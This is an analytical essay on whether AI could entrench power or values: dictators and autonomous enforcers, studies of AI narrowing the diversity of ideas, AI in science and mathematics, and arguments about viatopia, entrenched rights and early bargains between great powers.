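Caplan's succession argument is mainly about what heirs do with power, and on this point the evidence seems at first to go against him. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz conclude that most changes of leader create an opportunity for regime change but death in office does not. They studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime was still intact the following year in 87% of cases, and their article for Good Authority reports that it was still in power five years later in 76%.

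But a regime can survive and still change course, as the Soviet and Chinese regimes did after Stalin and Mao. Caplan's argument is about changes like these, which don't show up in a count of surviving regimes. If Stalin had never died, he might have prevented the Soviet reforms without making the regime last any longer.

### Whether crowds or insiders bring rulers down

Facial recognition is most useful against crowds, so its value to a ruler depends on how dangerous crowds are. Historically, insiders have been more dangerous. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites a count of 374 leaders who left office irregularly, of whom 246, or about two-thirds, fell to coups. Surveillance of public places offers little protection against generals and other insiders who already have access to the palace.

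The pattern reverses for rulers who have lasted 20 years, and revolts remove more than twice as many of them as coups do. By then a ruler has usually purged or bought off his rivals. This would make AI more useful to established rulers than to new ones.

Crowds and insiders are also harder to separate than these counts suggest. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count an ouster as a coup only if there was no mass protest. But they note that revolts often begin when the elite visibly splits, and usually succeed because security chiefs either refuse to protect the ruler or remove him themselves. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue that protest threatens a leader both directly and by making his allies more likely to desert him, and that mass nonviolent protest tends to be more threatening than violence. If AI kept crowds small, it might therefore also prevent some elite splits.

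The two combined in Kazakhstan. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the presidency in 2019 after 29 years but kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022 a rise in fuel prices set off large protests, and his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, used the crisis to force him out and arrest his allies. AI that dispersed the protesters might have helped Nazarbayev keep his power, but only if he, rather than Tokayev, had controlled it.

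### Enforcers who can refuse

*AGI and Lock-in* notes that some rebellions succeed because the security forces join in or stand aside, while others are strong enough to win even if those forces stay loyal. Security forces made up of machines that reliably obeyed the regime would never join in or stand aside, so rebels would have to be strong enough to defeat them.

A ruler would benefit even if machines replaced only some of his soldiers. Suppose he needs ten commanders to act against a crowd, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If autonomous weapons let him manage with two commanders, the chance that both obey is about 90%. The real difference could be larger, because an officer who sees another unit go home has much less reason to fire.

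China's police may already need fewer people. Police departments that bought facial recognition were hiring significantly fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. But facial recognition only identifies whom to arrest. Officers still have to make the arrest, and they can refuse. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself would remove that chance to refuse.

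Armies are moving towards autonomous weapons faster than governments are agreeing on rules for them. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules for these weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts now have two years to draft a text. Governments haven't decided whether it will be binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, December 2026). The memo, dated 30 November, sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

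The Geneva rules may do little to protect protesters even if they become binding. The treaty behind the talks, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covers wars, including civil wars, but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government that bought autonomous weapons for defence could still use them at home.

Even fully autonomous weapons would leave a ruler dependent on the people who program, repair and supply them. There would be far fewer of these people than there are soldiers, so they would be easier to watch and reward, but each would be more dangerous to the ruler. A general staging a coup today must persuade thousands of soldiers to follow him, or at least not to resist. The head of an automated army might need only the passwords. Replacing soldiers with machines could therefore protect a ruler from mutinies while making him more vulnerable to a handful of insiders,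 unless the machines obeyed him alone.

The same may apply beyond the army. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating a state's key functions could eventually reduce the human support anyone needs to seize or keep power.

### False data

A frightened population also makes a ruler's AI less reliable. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that rulers who concentrate power in their own hands surround themselves with "yes men", lose touch with the public and make mistakes. An AI that learned from what frightened people write would have the same problem.

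Suppose 200 of a regime's 1,000 officials privately oppose the ruler, and half of those complain about him in messages. An AI could easily find the 100 who complain. But if the ruler punishes them, the others will learn to keep quiet. The next version of the AI will train on messages from 900 officials who all sound loyal, including 100 who aren't. Caplan considers such hidden sceptics the greatest danger to totalitarian regimes.

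The objection is weaker against systems that record what people do. A dissident can easily write a loyal message but would find it much harder to hide a trip to a secret meeting. Facial recognition should therefore be less affected by false data than AI used to judge people's opinions. Reliable lie detection would weaken the objection further, though its developers would need examples of people whose real opinions they already knew.

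Suppressing protest can also deprive a government of information. Some researchers cited by Beraja and colleagues argue that news reports of local unrest help China's central government learn what local officials are hiding. If AI stops people from protesting about a corrupt mayor, he stays in office and Beijing may never hear about him. The country would look calmer while grievances that the government could easily have dealt with kept growing.

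### AI for the opposition

Opponents of a regime can also use AI. *AI-tocracy* cites several studies which found that social media and other communication technologies helped protest movements and populist parties in a wide range of countries. Language models could help a small group translate leaflets, analyse leaked documents or find weaknesses in the state's software. Chan and colleagues think that the spread of AI to many people could help preserve checks on power, and that better defensive technology could make the world more stable.

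How much this helps depends on what each use of AI requires. Anyone with access to a good model can write a leaflet, but tracking a whole city requires cameras on its streets and a database of its residents' faces. One Chinese police contract called for a system covering at least 30 million people. An opposition movement has no use for such a system and couldn't build one, so its best chance may be to persuade the people who run it to ignore what it shows them.

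## Whether AI narrows or widens the range of ideas

Even a well-defended regime is easier to change if people keep thinking of alternatives to it. The lock-in hypothesis of Qiu and colleagues predicts that people will do this less often because AI will repeat their opinions back to them. Testing this properly would take years, but researchers have already run many shorter experiments on whether people who use AI come up with similar ideas. The participants usually do, at least when the AI supplies the ideas.

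The question of whether AI narrows the range of ideas has three parts: whether it makes one person's work more varied, whether it makes a group's work more alike, and whether any narrowing lasts. Suppose ten novelists from different towns each set every book in their home town. AI then helps them write convincingly about other places, but it suggests the same five to everyone, and they all use those instead. Each novelist now has five settings rather than one, but the group has five rather than ten. A study can therefore find that AI helps individuals even when it also causes diversity loss, a measured fall in the variety of ideas in a group. If the novelists all returned to their home towns when they stopped using AI, the loss would be temporary.

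### Writers who take ideas from AI

Much of this research began with an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, which asked 293 people to write a short story. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get five. Another 600 people rated the stories by writers with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable. The less creative writers gained most.

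The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used a language model to turn each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for stories with similar content. On a scale where 100 means identical, stories by people working alone averaged about 90. Access to one AI idea raised the average by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The effect is statistically clear but small, and access to AI explained only about 4% of the variation in similarity. Each person wrote a single story, so the experiment can't show whether AI made anyone's own work more varied.

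A later version of the experiment suggests that the stories were alike partly because everyone got ideas from the same source. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), the AI suggested ideas using a range of personas. Writers who saw these ideas produced stories that were, if anything, slightly less alike than those of people working alone. The experiment had only 97 writers, but that was enough to make an increase in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's unlikely.

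*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People using AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people without it, so a typical AI user would score higher than about 61% of those working alone. But their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse, a much larger effect. Only a minority of the studies measured diversity, and all of them used models that are now old.

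The loss depends heavily on which part of the work people give to AI. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as a boring class or a messy room. Some wrote without AI, some saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing, and others invented a metaphor themselves and then saw AI explanations of it. The table shows how close each metaphor was, on average, to the centre of the others on the same topic, so a higher number means less variety.

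| | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests only explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

When people had to think of the metaphor themselves, they kept nearly all of their variety. When the AI generated it, both groups lost variety, and the non-native speakers no longer had a detectable advantage. AI explanations also made the writing more uniform in style, which Dong and Yakura found when they compared metaphors and explanations together.

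Individual writers still had a reason to accept the AI's metaphors, which independent raters scored as more apt and better explained. Native speakers' metaphors also seemed more novel with AI, by 4.8 points out of 100. The gains in novelty were largest among the weakest metaphors, so AI did more to prevent bad ideas than to produce brilliant ones. Dong and Yakura also asked three AI models to impersonate each writer based on details such as age, education and first language. The best model produced only about 75% as much variety as the people who wrote without AI.

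### Searching for one good idea

A company that wants a new product may not mind if most of its ideas are similar, because it needs only one very good one. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's ideas for products costing under $50 with students' ideas. GPT-4's ideas were less varied, but they were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth by customers' interest in buying them.

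Terwiesch and colleagues found ways to undo most of this loss. Newer models gave more varied ideas, as did combining models from different companies, assigning random personas, and asking for 1,000 ideas instead of 100. With enough of these measures, the AI covered nearly as wide a range as people did, though it rarely reached some of the areas they had explored. But a manager has a reason to seek variety only within her own company's list. If fifty companies each generate a long, varied list from the same models and choose the best item, they could all end up with the same product.

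Mixing people with AI can also help. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players tried to guess a hidden word and learned how close in meaning each guess was. Each new player saw the best guess from the previous round. Groups made up entirely of one AI model kept guessing words close to that hint, even when it was poor, and only 37% of their guesses were unique. In mixed groups, 58% of guesses were unique, and these groups had the best scores overall. All-human groups were slower but had caught up by the last two rounds.

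People in the mixed groups also guessed a greater variety of words than people in all-human groups. This is some evidence that AI can make a person's own work more varied, though a guessing game with one right answer is very different from politics or philosophy.

### Whether different models give the same answers

Using several companies' models protects variety only if the models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, the collection of conversations that Qiu and colleagues also used. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote exactly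 the same motto for a self-help page, although both were from the Qwen family.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that randomly paired answers are a poor comparison. Two descriptions of a phone case share a subject and a format even if they have no idea in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs had similarity scores above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is probably real. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much more alike the models' answers are than people's.

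The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor with many rare ones behind it. They measured this with the effective number of ideas,

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers that use idea i. Four equally common ideas give D = 4, but if one idea has 85% of the answers and three others have 5% each, D is only about 1.8. Among answers that committed to a single metaphor, the river had 85% and D was 1.86. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The rare metaphors matter because a user can get more of them by changing the prompt, without waiting for a company to retrain its model.

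Factual answers seem to be getting more varied. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) counted the distinct claims in 1.7 million answers from 27 models on 155 topics. Models released in 2025 gave substantially more varied answers than those released in late 2022, but every system offered fewer distinct claims than the top 40 Google results on the same topic. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, and on topics specific to a country, the models reflected English-language knowledge more than local knowledge. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that even frontier models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

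People who switch from web search to chatbots could therefore encounter fewer claims even as chatbots improve. How much they lose depends on how many search results they used to read, and someone who never looked past the first result may lose nothing.

### Whether the narrowing lasts

Few experiments have followed people after they stop using AI. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, studied 61 students for a week and surveyed them again 30 days later. The students' extra creativity disappeared when they lost access to ChatGPT, but their ideas remained unusually similar. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports that people who had received AI-written strategies for generating ideas also produced less varied ideas afterwards.

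These findings raise concern about habits, but a habit that lasts a month could still fade within a year. For a society to stagnate, the narrowing would also have to reach people who had never used the original AI. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It describes an experiment that placed 879 people and many copies of GPT-4o in small networks, where stories passed from one contributor to the next and each contributor elaborated on them. Li and colleagues reported that the AI-only networks started out more creative but became less varied over time, while mixed networks started out worse and gradually improved. Continued human participation may therefore prevent a lasting loss, so it matters whether people keep contributing once AI can do the work.

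### AI and the breadth of science

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), since published in *Nature*, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The study used a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. The model's classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

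Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. AI users who went on to lead a research project did so 1.37 years sooner. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned papers into embeddings and compared how widely batches of AI papers and batches of other papers spread. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower space. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The amount of available data explained where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity and funding explained little of it.

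The 4.63% is a difference between papers that use AI and papers that don't, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. If one biologist in a hundred switches to AI and moves to a topic with plenty of data, biology loses at most that person's previous topic. The loss would matter more if most biologists followed, and the share of biology papers that use AI has grown about fiftyfold since 1980. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who already preferred data-rich topics may have been quicker to adopt AI.

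Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They interpret this as "lonely crowds" of researchers who work on popular topics without building on each other's results. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) cautions that all these numbers depend on context and that less engagement isn't necessarily bad. For example, malaria researchers and people designing enzymes to break down plastic might both use a tool that predicts protein shapes, but they have little reason to cite each other. The papers that cited a given AI paper also covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited a non-AI paper.

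Other measures of novelty are more favourable to AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) covers 1.1 million papers. Almost 22% of the AI papers ranked in the top tenth for unusual combinations of existing knowledge, compared with under 10% of the others. Papers without AI were slightly more likely to introduce a new phrase, which is a rough sign of a new concept. AI may help scientists connect known ideas more than it helps them find new ones. The study classed 62% of its papers as using AI, so its sample and definition are very different from Hao and colleagues', and the results are hard to compare directly.

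Past data may also be a poor guide to the effects of more capable AI. Most of Hao and colleagues' data come from before chatbots, when AI was mainly used to find patterns in large datasets. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. In these models, scientists take on more novel work only when AI becomes capable enough.

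### The cost of leaving a paradigm

AI could also cause stagnation by making science more productive. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that scientists improve existing frameworks step by step and can miss a better one that would at first set them back. Careers, training and funding discourage them from switching. If AI speeds up research within the existing framework, scientists give up more by leaving it.

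Mabrok supports this argument with historical cases but doesn't estimate how AI has changed what scientists lose by switching frameworks. A made-up example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a field produces 10 results a year with its current framework, and a new one would produce 2 a year for its first ten years and 20 a year after that. Scientists who switched would make up their losses after 18 years. Now suppose AI triples output in the old framework.

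- If AI can never help the new framework, it will produce at most 20 results a year against 30, so switching never pays.
- If AI triples the new framework's output after the first ten years, scientists break even after about 19 years, almost as soon as before, but they give up far more results in the meantime.
- If AI also shortens the ten slow years to one, they break even within two years.

Whether AI traps a field therefore depends on how much it helps new approaches compared with established ones. New approaches have less data, and Hao and colleagues found that AI research concentrates where data are plentiful, which gives some support to Mabrok's argument.

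Mabrok also gives reasons why AI might help scientists escape. Its training data include abandoned theories, which it could match with current problems. He describes how Haithem Taha's group developed a new theory of lift by returning to a principle that the pioneers of flight could have used but didn't. An AI could try many such combinations, and it has no career to protect. But it might inherit scientists' prejudices, since it learns from what they wrote about which theories were worth pursuing.

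### Knowledge collapse

Researchers use the term "knowledge collapse" in two ways. Andrew Peterson, quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), uses it for a progressive narrowing of the knowledge that people can reach. Acemoglu and colleagues use it for a more extreme outcome, in which shared general knowledge eventually vanishes. In their economic model, this happens because good personal advice from AI discourages people from learning for themselves.

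The model's key assumption is that this general knowledge comes from human effort. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version:

next year's knowledge = (1 − δ) × this year's knowledge + λe

Here δ is the share of knowledge that is lost or goes out of date each year, e is people's effort, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds to what everyone knows. If people add 5 units of knowledge a year and 5% of the stock disappears each year, knowledge settles at 5 / 0.05 = 100 units. If AI leads them to halve their effort, it settles at 50. In the full model, knowledge can fall further, because people with less general knowledge also get less out of their own effort and may reduce it again.

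But if AI adds 2.5 units a year of its own, the stock returns to its original level of 100, and any larger contribution raises it higher. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include AI-generated knowledge and find that a collapse can still happen as long as this knowledge is an imperfect substitute for what people produce, but that some general knowledge survives.

How far people reduce their effort is also uncertain. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats, and that people may spend the time they save on harder problems. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that people in the model are identical within each generation and that generations never overlap. Robbins argues that including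 grandmothers, who pass on what they know in real societies, would change the main results.

### What AI's discoveries in mathematics show

This year's mathematical results are the clearest evidence that AI can add to general knowledge. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that anyone can check the counterexample very quickly, but brute force would have been highly unlikely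 to find it.

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. According to the theorem, computing a quantity called the permanent of a large table of numbers takes impractically many additions and multiplications.

These results, which include overturning a conjecture by Erdős, are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only repeat what people already think. They don't contradict the study by Hao and colleagues, which left out mathematics. In the natural sciences, researchers using AI tend to study topics with plenty of data, but a mathematician can test an unusual idea without data by checking whether the proof works.

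But people had posed all three questions. People also posed the problems behind the 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI released in October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 of them. This is strong evidence that AI can find new answers, but much weaker evidence that it can find new questions. A society that solved all its known problems could still stagnate if nobody posed new ones.

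Answers often lead to new questions, though. If Erdős's limit is wrong, mathematicians will want to know the right one, and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture leaves the two-dimensional case unsettled. These questions are close to the original ones, and a new field of mathematics would be better evidence of widening. AI has also helped to suggest questions directly. Mabrok cites 2021 work in which machine learning found patterns in mathematical data that led to new conjectures. It will take years to see whether this year's proofs lead to new subjects or mostly settle old questions.

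### Thin papers

Many of the papers that AI helps people write are much less impressive. On 1 October, arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

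The moderators' complaint is about individual papers, and a thousand narrow papers on different subjects could still cover a wide range of ideas. The greater danger may be that original work becomes harder to find. Suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 monthly papers contain an original idea, and that the total then doubles with no more original ones. Someone who reads 100 papers at random will find two or three original ideas instead of five. If AI also doubled the number of original papers, the reader would find as many as before, and science would have twice as many new ideas. The number of submissions is the same in both cases, so counting them can't show which has happened. A cap on submissions doesn't separate original work from the rest either, since it limits a scientist with three original papers in a month as much as one with three thin ones.

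## Whether a lasting order would be a failure

A permanent ban on slavery and a permanent tyranny would both count as lock-in. Hardly anyone would call the ban a failure, so a lasting order can't be bad simply because it lasts.

Lawmakers have tried to make both good and bad rules permanent. In March 1861, weeks before the American Civil War, Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. The war began before enough states had ratified it. West Germany's founders used the same device in 1949 to protect human dignity, and no later parliament may remove that protection by amendment. Many Americans in 1861 thought slavery was right, so the advice to make only good things permanent is useful only to people who can tell which things are good.

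### Why today's values may contain serious errors

MacAskill doubts that people can yet tell whether a lasting order would be a failure. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that every generation has been confident about what a perfect society would look like, and wrong in ways its descendants found obvious. His argument holds even if each modern belief is very likely to be right. Suppose a society permanently adopts 30 moral principles, each with a 97% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is only about 40%.

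The errors most likely to survive may be those whose victims can't complain. As Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out, people who suffered discrimination helped to end it by arguing, protesting and going on strike. Chickens can't do any of this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might not protest either if developers designed them to enjoy servitude, and a permanent ban on slavery written today might not cover them.

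Societies have corrected some errors without anyone changing their mind. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. In an essay on path dependence published by Forethought, MacAskill raises the possibility that moral progress works the same way. Suppose a fifth of adults accept a new moral view, and no adult ever changes their mind. If 2% of adults are replaced each year by young people, three-fifths of whom accept the view, a majority will accept it after about 69 years. If nobody dies, or if parents and AI developers give every new mind the existing mix of opinions, support will stay at a fifth forever.

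*AGI and Lock-in* cautions that nobody knows how large an effect generational change has. Adults also change their minds. Support for same-sex marriage among Americans rose from about 27% in 1996 to about 70% in 2021. Replacing 2% of adults a year could not explain a rise that fast, even if every new adult had been in favour. But MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs. A believer could choose to be permanently certain of a religion, and others might face social pressure to make their loyalty to a cause irreversible. If people fixed their beliefs in this way, society would lose persuasion as a source of correction, as well as generational change.

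But change is useful only if it tends to be for the better. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether moral progress might be a random walk. If present values are a lucky result, a thousand more years of change would probably make them worse. MacAskill replied that good arguments influence what people believe, though he thinks only weakly. History is poor evidence for either side, because people who judge the past by modern values will find that values have moved towards modern ones. Even a weak influence could add up over centuries, but someone who thinks arguments have no influence has a good reason to preserve the values they have now.

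### Rights and treaties worth fixing

A person who is sure slavery is wrong gains little from leaving the question open. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that making some basic human rights permanent might be good, and that some stability may be necessary to stop worse values from becoming permanent later. A society that keeps every option open can still choose tyranny, and choosing it once could make it permanent.

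MacAskill notes that failing to entrench one's values can look reckless. For example, a democrat who leaves the future open risks an eventual fascist takeover. But a fascist can make the same argument about democracy, so it gives every group, right or wrong, a reason to entrench itself before its rivals do. The argument for entrenchment is more persuasive for a few protections that rival groups could all accept, such as a ban on weapons that could destroy civilization. However, MacAskill thinks even a short list of shared norms could gradually lead to a much more thorough lock-in.

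Treaties are another candidate. Two governments may both prefer compromise to conflict but fail to reach an agreement, because neither can be sure the other will keep its word. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that they jointly design AI systems whose goals represent both sides, and give them the military power to enforce the compromise. In MacAskill's version, each country keeps its own forces, but every military and police AI in both countries obeys the treaty. Each side would have to inspect the other's AI closely enough to confirm that it obeys, which nobody can do yet.

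Such a treaty could spare both countries a war, but the same technology would work equally well for a permanent agreement between two dictators to return each other's dissidents.

### Bargains that have to come early

One drawback of waiting until people are wiser is that some bargains are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. Similarly, a homeowner can insure a house against a lightning strike only before it happens. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to a race between the United States and China.

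Suppose each country controls 10 units of resources. One of them will win a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1, and each has an even chance of winning. The example assumes that every tenfold increase is worth the same to them, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth

½ × log₁₀(10,000) + ½ × log₁₀(1) = 2

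to each country, which is also the value of a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each would give both of them fifty times that. Once one country has won, however, sharing would cost it 5,000 units and gain it nothing.

The table shows how the room for a bargain shrinks as one side pulls ahead.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Units left to bargain over |
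|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | None |

Both sides would accept an even split until the leader's chance reaches about 92%. Forethought also shows that the expected gain from a deal shrinks over time whatever the starting odds, so in theory both countries should want to agree as early as possible.

The result depends heavily on how much the countries value a guarantee. If twice the resources were twice as good, an even chance of 10,000 units would be worth 5,000.5, and each country would narrowly refuse a guaranteed 5,000. A leader with limitless ambitions might think this way, though the losses from a war would still be a reason to make a deal. The bargain also leaves out everyone outside the two countries. They may still prefer two powers to one, because people could compare the two systems and the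 two sides could trade.

An agreement to share would have to hold even when one side realises it could take everything. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken such promises. The full paper suggests that the two countries could grow in step so that neither gained a decisive lead, or build a joint AI-run force to police the deal. They could also agree for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent would prove to be. A short agreement limits the harm from a mistake but also provides less insurance. Whoever is stronger when a deal expires will dictate the next one, and both sides may race to be in that position.

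Individuals could make similar bargains. Someone might give up part of a possible fortune in space resources in return for a guaranteed minimum if that fortune never arrived. But people might sign away things they don't understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, leaving a few insiders extremely rich.

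Forethought proposes several guardrails:

- People would have to show that they understood a deal before entering it.
- Judges or a future AI could void a deal that was clearly unwise given what the parties could have known when they signed it.
- Nobody could commit more than a fixed share, perhaps 10%, of their future resources.
- Society could limit what the winners did with their gains, for example by forbidding weapons.

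A cap is probably the most reliable of these guardrails, since it limits the damage even when everyone's judgement is poor. But it would also defeat the purpose of a deal between great powers, which works by committing nearly everything. No court could void such a deal either, so the guardrails are weakest where a mistake would do the most damage.

### Viatopia, and who could amend it

MacAskill proposes settling how decisions are made while leaving the result open. He calls the goal viatopia, a society that isn't yet ideal but is well placed to become nearly as good as possible. He compares pursuing it to lost travellers climbing to high ground before choosing a route. A viatopia would have wealth, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe, which are useful whatever people eventually want. It would also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time.

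In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether the idea was vacuous. MacAskill agreed it was mainly a framework, but said it rules some things out. It counts against handing the world to an AI that pursues one moral theory, and against rushing to collect AI's benefits at the risk of a bad lock-in. He also thinks it counts against concentrating power, because any single ruler probably has the wrong values.

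His list of desirable features includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement, so somebody must decide how hard it should be to amend. MacAskill and Wiblin both liked the comparison with the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, which in MacAskill's words locked in "a method that doesn't involve lock-in itself". But the Constitution's amendment rules also protected slavery and the slave trade. The delegates barred any amendment that would end the Atlantic slave trade before 1808, and they required three-quarters of the states to ratify any amendment. There were 15 slave states in 1860, enough to block abolition even among today's 50 states. The Thirteenth Amendment passed only because the South had rebelled and lost. If AI systems had enforced the original procedure and prevented the rebellion, slavery could have lasted until some of the slave states agreed to end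 it.

An easier procedure would let a temporary majority abolish future votes. An AI judge could try to tell good amendments from bad ones, but its designers would have to choose its standards. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that his views on how widely to share power, and on whether AIs or future generations should have a say, are still changing. Until someone answers those questions, the concept of viatopia covers what a good procedure would achieve but leaves open who could correct a flawed one.

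A partial remedy is to make arrangements lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. Defenders of an old rule would then have to win support for it again, and they might fail even when the rule is worth keeping.

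Another worry is that a society devoted to choosing well might become worse at it. The long reflection, MacAskill's proposed centuries of moral debate, is one possible form of viatopia. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, called it "spectacularly bad". Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argued that groups suffer in war and commerce when they misunderstand the world. Without that pressure, ideas could spread because they are fun to believe or show loyalty. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and would use moral arguments to demand a larger share. Larks has little evidence beyond a comparison of universities with businesses, and admits that the proposal doesn't clearly forbid growth. But the argument is still a reason for a viatopia to keep some practical test of people's ideas.

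### Whether reflection would lead to the same values

The choice of procedure would matter much less if careful reflection led most people to similar values. Almost any order would then do, provided it let people keep thinking and act on their conclusions. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

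Some evidence supports this view. People with very different beliefs already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many moral disputes are partly about facts, which AI could help to settle. But health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people may agree about them only until everyone has enough. Present agreement is also weak evidence of where reflection would end. Views that are close now could diverge with more reflection, just as two people who set out from the same place are still close after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles. Some past agreement also came from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

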